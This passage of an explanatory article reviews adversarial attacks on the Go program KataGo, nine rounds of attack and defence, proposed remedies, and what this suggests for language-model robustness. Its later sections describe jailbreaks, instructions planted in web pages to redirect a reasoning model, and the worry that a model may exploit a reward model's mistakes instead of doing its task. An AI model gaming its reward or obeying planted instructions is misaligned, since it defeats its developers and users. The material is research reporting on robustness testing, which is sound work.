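The 18% came from a trial in which the researchers retrained the 2022 network on ten mixtures of existing games. The network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, and was slow to learn to beat the adversary when self-play supplied 95% or more. The researchers settled on 90%, which required only 82% of the games to be self-play because a self-play game yields twice as much data for the policy head.

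This share is far larger than the few tenths of a percent in Wu's repair, because the researchers were willing to give up some strength in ordinary games. They also used whole games against the adversary instead of hand-made positions. The network needs more games to learn the same thing this way, but nobody has to know which circular groups to show it.

They ended each defence stage when the network's win rate against the adversary stopped rising, then chose a saved version with a high win rate, preferably one where the versions just before and after it also did well. They had no single rule for ending an attack stage, but usually stopped once the adversary won most of its games at a target number of visits or had used up a rough budget. From round 6 on, they no longer expected the adversaries to reach deep search and planned to give each about 250 million training steps.

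| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Deepest victim search in the attack stage | The adversary's ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 visits | small living group inside; the ring often has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | very large group inside |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | small group at the edge of the adversary's own area |
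| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | much the same, but a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | much the same |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | inside group with two or three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | inside group usually with one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | small diamond of stones inside a square ring |

### What the network learned

Each network quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games when it searched 256 positions (visits) a move, but it seldom reached 100%, even against such a weak player. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days of training didn't remove the remaining losses. With very little search, the networks stayed vulnerable throughout. The final network's win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% early in its training to 74% at the end, while its win rate at 300 visits stayed near 97%.

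With at least 16 visits, the networks also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. The training window of recent games was large enough to include games from every previous round, so each network was still practising against all its old opponents. This probably helped, though the researchers hadn't planned it.

The adversaries did not have this help, because they trained for longer with a smaller window, and the games from one round had dropped out by the end of the next. They still beat the networks from earlier rounds, so attacks that beat the newest network usually worked on earlier ones too.

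The ninth and last adversary, which no network was trained against, won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all the adversaries before it took 7,337 GPU-days. That is 26% of the final network's total, which includes KataGo's own training and the adversaries used in the defence. Counting only the work after the 2022 network and its first attacker, the defence took about 4,400 GPU-days, and the last adversary took another 1,005 to beat the final network at these rates.

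### Attackers from outside the sequence

A real attacker wouldn't have taken part in the previous eight rounds. To imitate one, the researchers took a snapshot of the original adversary from before it learned to build rings and trained it directly against the final network. The training took 1,401 GPU-days, under 5% of the compute used to train the network, and the resulting adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits. After about 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the 2022 network.

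The atari adversary is named for the many stones it leaves in atari. It gets the network to build a long ring that includes several *bamboo joints*, shapes in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other and stays connected, so players consider the joint very safe. The adversary surrounds the ring until it is nearly out of liberties and then threatens to split a joint. The network connects, as it would in an ordinary game, but this leaves the ring with one liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The network could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones in atari.

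This attack won only 4% of its games against a deeper search of 4,096 visits, and its training had levelled off. A second outside attacker, which started from the finished original adversary and passes on its first few moves, did even better than the first at 512 visits and about as badly at 4,096.

The ninth adversary showed that the network was not safe at high search, but with only these two tests the researchers might have concluded that it was. Testing only against old adversaries would have suggested that it was safe almost everywhere. A fresh attacker is a better test because the defender has not trained against it, but one fresh attacker is a small sample.

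### When an attacker gets stuck

A weak attacker can easily make a defence look strong. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversaries did badly once their opponents searched 16 positions or more, so someone who stopped after round 8 could have reported a network that beat every known attack, including one trained specifically against it.

Tseng and colleagues think these networks were no safer than the final one, mainly because the ninth adversary beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits. Two of the stuck adversaries trained for only about 300 GPU-days each, but a lack of training can't be the whole explanation, since the fifth adversary trained for 862 GPU-days and never got past 32 visits.

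Alternatively, the networks of rounds 5, 6 and 8 may have been about as easy to beat in principle as the others but taken longer to learn to beat, since the ninth adversary's win rate rose faster than those of the adversaries that got stuck. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out with one attacker per round.

The seventh round shows how much a result can depend on when training stops. The researchers planned to train that adversary for 200 million steps, but at about 190 million its win rate began to climb noticeably faster, so they let it run to 372 million. Had the climb begun slightly later, round 7 might have been counted among the defence's apparent successes.

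A stuck attacker also wastes the next defence stage, because the network then trains against an opponent it can nearly beat already. The researchers say it is unclear how useful such rounds are. The final network was trained against one of the stuck adversaries, so it probably got less than nine rounds' worth of useful training.

### Nine rings that look alike to a person

A Go player would see the rings in the table as variations on one trick. The group inside varies in size and may contain a ko or two, but the defence is nearly always to capture it in time, and someone who can beat one of these adversaries can almost certainly beat the others. A network that had learned to count the liberties of a closed ring correctly should also have coped with all of them.

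The networks evidently learned something narrower than a general rule, since a new ring beat them in most rounds. They did generalise a little. The researchers tested them against the adversary that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network with a ring around a "double cut", a shape that none of the tested networks had trained on. From the 2022 network to the round 4 network, each resisted this adversary better than the last. The improvement then stopped, despite five more rounds of training. If the networks had been approaching a general rule, the gains would probably have continued.

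The ninth adversary's small diamond also worked against KataGo's December 2023 network, which the adversary had never played. It won 66% of its games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, even though that network had a different design and a different set of training rings. In the reverse test, the double-cut adversary won only about 5% of its games against the final network of the nine rounds. This suggests that the automated method had covered more kinds of ring than Wu's collection had by then. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the double-cut adversary relied on an unusually narrow shape and nobody retrained it against its new opponent.

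### The final network on the three tests

The final network is clearly not human-robust. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur who took over from it at the right moment would make the correct decision almost every time.

The defence did better at increasing the compute needed to train an attack. Beating the 2022 network in 97% of games at 4,096 visits took 2,223 GPU-days. The best known attack on the final network took more than three times as much compute and won 59% of games at the same setting. That compute is probably well above the minimum needed, because it includes several adversaries that got stuck. Still, the two outside attackers tried a more direct method and had almost no success at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds do seem to have increased the compute needed to attack the network when it searches deeply. An attack at 512 visits still took little compute.

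The repeated training also weakened KataGo at ordinary play, though it is still far stronger than any person. The researchers rate the final network at 5,017 Elo points with 4,096 visits, 107 below the 2022 network. The 2022 network, which anyone can download, beats it in 66% of games when both use that many visits, a higher win rate than the ninth adversary's.

The network also fails the test for inference compute, which requires extra search to improve its results against every attacker in the threat model faster than against a copy of itself with fixed search. It meets this standard against the atari adversary. Against the ninth adversary, however, 16 times as much search cut its losses only from 59% to 42%, a much slower improvement than against the copy.

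### Why attacking cost 18 times as much

Over the nine rounds, the attack stages took 5,114 GPU-days and the defence stages 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. In the most lopsided case, the fourth adversary took 1,195 GPU-days to train and the next network learned to beat it in 12.

The defending network has the easier task because the adversary shows it the winning attack in the games they play. The adversary has to find a new attack without examples, against a victim that already handles the known ones. It also has to play many of its games against a victim that searches deeply, and those games take the most compute.

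The exact ratio depends on what one counts, but no reasonable count would bring it close to one. It falls to about 15 without the ninth adversary, which no network trained against. The fourth adversary's total also includes 420 GPU-days that the researchers later thought they could have saved.

Learning to resist an attack takes much less compute than finding one, but this favours the defender only when the attack is already known. To resist unknown attacks, the defender has to find nearly all of them, while an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues therefore see the attack stage as the bottleneck. If training adversaries took a tenth of the compute, the same budget would allow several times as many rounds.

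### Remedies that nobody has proved in Go

The researchers suggest several approaches, but nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against the ring attack. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from other games, many of them small and most with hidden information.

One suggestion is to generate more attacks with less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a game-playing program goes wrong. It needs no trained attacker, and the work contrasts it with the compute-heavy search and training behind the KataGo attack. Wu assembled roughly this kind of collection by hand, so an automatic version could suit Go. But the method would still have to identify which positions are bad for KataGo, and KataGo's own evaluations are wrong in exactly those positions.

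The variety of attacks matters as much as the compute needed to train them. In the nine rounds, each adversary started from the previous one and trained only against the latest network, which may encourage narrow attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, found that training an attacker against several defenders at once made its attacks more diverse.

*Beyond the Board* also names *latent adversarial training* as a possible next step. The trainer disturbs the numbers inside the network until its answer goes wrong, then trains it to answer correctly despite the disturbance. This is much faster than training an adversary to find board positions that fool the network, and it might cover rings that nobody has built yet. But the disturbances may not correspond to any position that could occur in a game, in which case the network would learn to resist disturbances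 that no real attack would cause.

#### Populations of opponents

Another approach is to replace plain self-play with training against a population of agents. Tseng and colleagues cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which trained in a "league" where some agents had only to find weaknesses in others. They also cite a more general method, *Policy-Space Response Oracles* (PSRO).

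PSRO keeps a pool of strategies. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes the standard version, in which each step computes the equilibrium mixture of the strategies in the pool, trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds it to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the first step adds paper. The best mixture of those two is all paper, so the next step adds scissors. With all three in the pool, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it.

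In Go, the pool might start with the 2022 network. The best response to it would be something like the ring adversary, and the best response to that would be a network that can handle rings. PSRO would begin much as the nine rounds did, but later adversaries would face a mixture of networks instead of only the newest. It would also take a lot of computation because, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, every step requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. In the Go experiment, the attacker's half of such a step took an average of 568 GPU-days.

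Recent work on PSRO has tried to reduce this burden or improve the result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, identify playing out the games as the main bottleneck and limit the pool to a small window of strategies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability than earlier variants, but the sequential games it was tested on, such as Liar's Dice and two tiny forms of poker, are too different from Go for us to infer much about how the method would perform there.

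Rudolph and colleagues compared PSRO with self-play on Liar's Dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough for a computer to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly, usually in under two minutes, so a defence can't look strong just because an attacker failed to find its weaknesses. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO did not beat well-tuned self-play with standard methods, and in three of the five games it did poorly. The comparison covered only the original PSRO and stopped each run at 10 million steps, when the methods were probably still improving. Even so, it undermines the assumption that training with a population is bound to be safer than self-play.

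#### DeepNash and its successors

The same comparison included the training method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues also list this method as a candidate. It is a form of self-play that adds a penalty to stop the strategy from swinging back and forth, so that training settles near a Nash equilibrium. It matched the standard methods in some cases but usually did worse.

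Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, had more success with a related idea in Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, trains with a strong penalty early on and a weaker one later, and it also searches during play. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, even though he knew it would not adapt to him and had 20 games over three weeks to look for a weakness.

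That is a harder test than most game programs face. For example, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their program by plain self-play and judged it by its place on a public ladder and by matches against the two strongest humans. But a champion with three weeks is no substitute for a trained adversary, because people had played strong Go programs for years before an adversary trained for a million games learned to exploit the circular-group weakness.

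DeepNash's method may also address the wrong problem. In games with hidden information, good play requires some randomness, and ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies without settling. Go has no hidden information, and a perfect player would never need to randomise. KataGo's trouble with circular groups seems to come from training on too few of them, and a penalty that steadies training won't necessarily produce more.

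#### Updating during use

The last suggestion is to keep training KataGo while it is under attack instead of freezing it. KataGo could then learn from each game it lost, and the nine rounds show that this learning takes little compute. An adversary that took 1,195 GPU-days to train might stop working after 12 GPU-days of updates.

This works only if the attacker has to practise against the version that is learning. Anyone can download a KataGo network and train against the copy in private, and the developers would not know until the finished attack appeared. The method would work better for a program that runs only on its owner's servers.

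Updating a program may also make it easier to exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tested a narrower kind of updating, in which programs briefly retrain at every decision to refine their play in the current position but don't learn from past defeats. In two small card games, one of the methods seemed to raise exploitability slightly when it started from the strongest strategies, even with extra training time. The retraining relies on noisy estimates, and a strategy that is already good has more to lose from that noise than to gain from retraining.

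## Judging what the result says about other AI systems

Losing a game of Go harms nobody, but Tseng and colleagues worked on the weakness because they think Go is one of the easier settings in which to build a program that never fails badly. Their three defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. They therefore argue that people should not count on high average skill to make other AI systems reliable.

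### Why Go should have been easy

A system's *average-case* performance is how well it does in the situations it normally faces, and its *worst-case* performance is how well it does when somebody picks the situation to make it fail. KataGo's rating measures its average-case performance, while its results against a trained adversary give a rough idea of its worst-case performance.

Tseng and colleagues give several reasons to expect good worst-case play in Go. KataGo plays far above human level, whereas in 2024 image classifiers and language models still struggled to surpass people on average. An opponent can attack only by playing legal moves. Because Go is a contest, a program that learns by playing practises against an opponent from the start. The researchers also had a specific attack to defend against, which people understand well enough to teach novices how to stop.

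Another reason is the possible trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Some researchers think that making an image classifier resistant to tampering makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it may rely on faint patterns that are usually informative but easy to alter. Go has no such conflict in principle, since a perfect player could not be exploited. In practice, the nine rounds of attack and defence did weaken KataGo at ordinary play, but only by about 100 Elo points.

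An attacker has fewer options against a Go program than against a language model, but still far too many for anyone to check. A player who chooses among 200 moves on each of 150 turns has 200^150 possible sequences, or about 10^345. Language models read text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words), often from a vocabulary of around 50,000. With a vocabulary that size, there are about as many possible prompts of 73 tokens, or a few sentences, as there are move sequences for the Go player, and attackers can write prompts thousands of tokens long.

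In July 2024, Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported reactions to the failed defences. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the study "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as intended. Adam Gleave, who led the research, said that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect in the near term of fixing *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its training should prevent.

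The Go results support Casper's statement better than Gleave's. One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that superhuman average skill guarantees good worst-case behaviour, and KataGo is a clear one. Gleave's prediction also assumes that whatever made the repairs fail in Go exists in chatbots, which the Go experiments can't establish.

### Objections to the general lesson

Gleave has recalled that when the project started, about half of the people who commented on it thought he was very unlikely to find a weakness. The other half told him that such weaknesses obviously existed and that there was no point in demonstrating one. He thought a weakness was likely but didn't know how easy it would be to find. The results lowered his estimate of how much robustness improves with scale.

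One objection is that David Wu built KataGo to play well in ordinary games, not to avoid its worst losses, and kept ring positions to a tiny share of its training. A developer who put robustness first might do much better. The nine rounds partly answer this, because they gave the adversary's games far more weight and the final network still lost to a new attacker. But the defence stages took only about 1% of the compute used to train that network. Nobody has trained a strong Go program from scratch with robustness as the main aim, so the objection still has force.

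Critics also point to the attacker's advantages. The victim never changed, and the adversary could query the victim's network throughout its search and train for a million games. A company that runs a model on its own servers could notice such heavy use, restrict it, or replace the model before the attack was ready. This is a good reason to doubt that outsiders could repeat the attack on a private system, though some might practise on a similar public one. The objection doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can compute gradients and so have more access than the Go adversary had. Once the adversary had found the exploit, Kellin Pelrine could use it without access to the victim's network.

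The same conditions can arise when a developer trains a model. Many developers train a language model with a *reward model*, a second network that scores the first one's answers in place of human judges. While the reward model is frozen, the language model can submit as many answers as the developer allows and learns to produce the ones that score highest. This is much like victim-play, with the reward model as the victim. The researchers behind the Go attack therefore worry that a system may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of doing its task.

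One critic replied that developers repeat the process with fresh human ratings, which correct the latest mistake, so a weak reward model only means that the developer needs more ratings. Gleave agreed for the basic method, but he argued that the number of ratings might grow very steeply and that the correction fails when people can't judge the answers themselves. The Go experiments partly fit both positions, because every defence stage soon corrected the known mistake and most attack stages then found another.

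Defences also made attacks need more training. If that amount kept rising, most attackers would eventually give up, which would be good enough for many uses. But it hasn't risen steadily, and the last published attack on KataGo's official networks needed much less additional training than the two before it.

Self-play is probably not the whole cause of the ring weakness, since a network that learned from human games shared it. This weakens the remaining objection, that self-play leaves blind spots that broader training doesn't. KataGo learned Go from its own games, while language models learn from text by a huge number of people with different habits and aims, but this broader training hasn't protected language models from jailbreaks.

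### Whether KataGo is superhuman

In early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* drew a blunter conclusion from Pelrine's victories. The post originally called Go "unsolved", but readers objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play. AI researchers had been using the word loosely for games in which machines beat people. The author changed the title and suggested talking about Go the way people talk about StarCraft.

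One commenter found this misleading as well, writing that a program rather than people had found the strategy, using a substantial share of the compute that KataGo's own training took. The author answered that a chess player preparing to meet Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated player, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a flaw in one of Carlsen's favourite openings and the player won with it, the player would have beaten Carlsen, just as if a friend or a book had supplied the move.

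The commenter then imagined a perfect simulation of Carlsen that the challenger could query millions of times, and doubted that a win prepared this way would count as the challenger's own. The author replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so the challenger would need something short and general enough to apply on an unfamiliar board, which a human trainer would call a strategy. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a weak player could exploit as the adversary exploits KataGo.

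Most of this is a dispute about who deserves the credit. The source of the strategy matters less for judging KataGo, because real opponents can prepare with any tools they have. It is more useful to distinguish claims about ordinary games from claims about all games. KataGo beats any human who tries to play good Go against it without a handicap, as Shin Jin-seo acknowledged in 2026 when he asked for two stones. But humans could beat both the 2022 network and its repaired successor of December 2023.

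In the Scientific American article, Gleave said that his team now writes "typically superhuman", and Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. These qualifications matter to anyone who relies on a program that other people want to defeat. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games loses little by ignoring its worst case.

Liberties and the difference between live and dead groups are among the first things a Go player learns, and the post's author had been certain that strong programs understood them. The programs had instead learned something similar that worked in nearly all their training games. The author took this as evidence against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts.

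The author wrote that the seriousness of the problem depends on whether KataGo has nearly the right concepts with one or two faults, or so many errors that somebody can always train a new adversary. The later experiments suggest the second, at least for rings, since the repaired networks kept losing to new variations. Another reader of the research compared this with how people judge a race between two groups. If one has 23 liberties and the other 22, a player can apply a rule to know which will win without imagining 45 moves. The program may only have an approximation of this rule that usually gives the same answer.

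### Evidence from other games

Tseng and colleagues cite attacks on other game-playing programs, including simulated robots and the replica of AlphaZero, all from before 2023. These cases show that the KataGo result was not unique. But the victims were weaker, and all had learned through self-play or something close to it, so the cases add little evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

Poker is a more hopeful case, because it suggests that some game programs can be hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues mention *counterfactual regret minimization*, the method behind a program that beat professional players at two-player poker in 2017. It trains by repeatedly shifting towards the choices that would have done better in earlier games, and in two-player zero-sum games the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. The method is therefore designed to produce low exploitability,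 whereas low exploitability is only a hoped-for result of KataGo's training. But the method has to consider every kind of situation the players can reach, or a simplified version of the game, and nobody has made this work for Go, so it doesn't provide a recipe for larger games.

### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Go programs differ too much from chatbots to settle Gleave's prediction, so it makes sense to look at language models directly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether size alone makes them safer. Two of the Go researchers, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, worked on it, so it isn't an independent check of their general view.

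The researchers tested models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. They trained most of them to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam, and then used automated attacks that add a short string to a text to change the model's answer. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model classified wrongly after it. Leaving out the texts it already got wrong separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

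Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But when the task was to spot spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when models compared the lengths of two words. The smallest and largest Pythia models classified at least 98% and 99% of ordinary emails correctly, respectively, so their normal accuracy gave little hint of how they would do under attack.

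They also tested adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked texts. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but more compute, because each example takes more compute to process. At every model size the team studied, attacks on the defended models still succeeded more often when both sides increased their compute by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs 1.4 times as much compute for the same success rate. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it has about 1.4 times as much as it needs, so the attack succeeds more often.

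More encouragingly, the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The trend also gives some support to one reader's guess that today's Go networks may be about a thousand times too small to get rid of most such weaknesses. The reader based this on theory that a network needs far more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. Nobody has tested the guess, and a network that large would be extremely slow to train by self-play.

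### Whether more time to reason helps

KataGo can search more before it moves, and some language models can write out more reasoning before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how more reasoning affects robustness to attacks in two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, and did not train the models against the attacks.

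Some of the tasks had a single right answer. In one, the model had to do arithmetic despite a message planted to make it answer 42. In another, it had to look up a fact on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to print a certain word. On these tasks, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In a few cases the rate rose at first, probably because a model has to think a little before it can follow the attacker's instructions.

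The results were mixed for requests that break a safety policy. Such policies leave room for interpretation, and even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. An automated attacker could often find a wording for which answering wasn't clearly a violation, and extra reasoning didn't reliably stop these attacks. The researchers compare a model to a judge who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix an unclear one. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules determine who has won, so in that respect Gleave is right that Go is simpler.

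The findings still look better than the record on image classifiers, which Zaremba and colleagues use as a contrast. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said his field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". One of the best results they cite comes from a classifier trained in 2024 on about five billion examples. It labels 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 71% after an attacker changes each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

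The Go experiments are a reason for caution about the language-model results. More search also made KataGo much safer against attackers that had trained against versions that searched less, but KataGo then lost to attackers that had trained against versions that searched more. In one of OpenAI's main tests, the automated attacker got at most 25 attempts at a time, while the original cyclic adversary learned from about a million games. A stricter test would train an attacker for a long time against models that reason at length. OpenAI's researchers did look for attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. One tries to make the model think less, and they suspect that another could trap it in unproductive thought.

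Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller, publicly available reasoning models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) But the earlier work had assumed that the attacker can't see the reasoning. When Wu and Xiang let the attacker see it, models became less robust the more they reasoned. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger completely, because an attacker may be able to extract it, and models that use tools as they reason face further risks. The attacker's level of access therefore makes a large difference for these models, as critics of the Go attack argued it does in Go.

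*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps a model resist attacks more when the attacked input resembles its training data. Models that are already somewhat robust should therefore gain the most from reasoning longer. In one supporting test, weaker attacks left the inputs closer to the training data, and extra reasoning began to help even the less robust models.

Much the same seems to happen in Go, where extra search helped KataGo more once its network had trained on circular groups. If the hypothesis holds, developers have to improve training and computation during use together, because they can't rely on extra computation to make up for gaps in training.

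### Testing systems before release

Wu had already seen several Go programs misjudge rings before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that could create such a position in a real game and win with it, reliably enough for people to copy the method. The project is often cited as a success for automated testing because the attacker found in one project what years of public use had missed, but Wu's earlier observation qualifies that claim somewhat.

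Readers disagreed about whether people could have found the weakness unaided. One estimated that a group of strong players would list the idea among their first thousand, and that 100 players testing one idea a week would get through the list in ten weeks. Others thought this unlikely. Large numbers of players had used strong programs for years, and many would have enjoyed beating them. The lack of earlier reports is some evidence that the trick is hard to find by hand, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people used the programs to study and few searched systematically for a way to win.

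Experience with other software supports the automated approach. *Fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs, regularly uncovers faults in code that experts have reviewed for years. Because people tend to overlook the same things, an automated search can find faults that many reviewers have missed. In 2023 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy used a variant of fuzzing to find a flaw in AMD processors that let one program read another's data.

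Ratings and a long record of satisfied users are therefore poor evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case. A better test is to train an attacker against the exact version due for release, and to train a new one after each repair. The developer is well placed to do this because it has the weights and older versions like those that made the Go adversary's training possible. Tseng and colleagues recommend systematic tests of this kind in other fields, especially where AI systems are beginning to surpass people.

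A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Gleave has said that the team considered cancelling the run that produced the cyclic adversary because it seemed to be making no progress against the patched KataGo. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later its win rate rose sharply. If they had stopped, they could have reported in good faith that KataGo withstood a sustained attack. A developer who reports that an attack failed should also publish how much compute it used, what access the attacker had and why the run ended.

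To learn more from such tests, Howe and colleagues suggest running the attack at several budgets and plotting how its success rate changes. A rate that is low but still climbing is a warning. This is fairly easy for their text attacks, since each one takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. The cyclic adversary took a tenth or more of the compute used to train KataGo, and few developers of the largest models would use that share on a single attacker that might get stuck.
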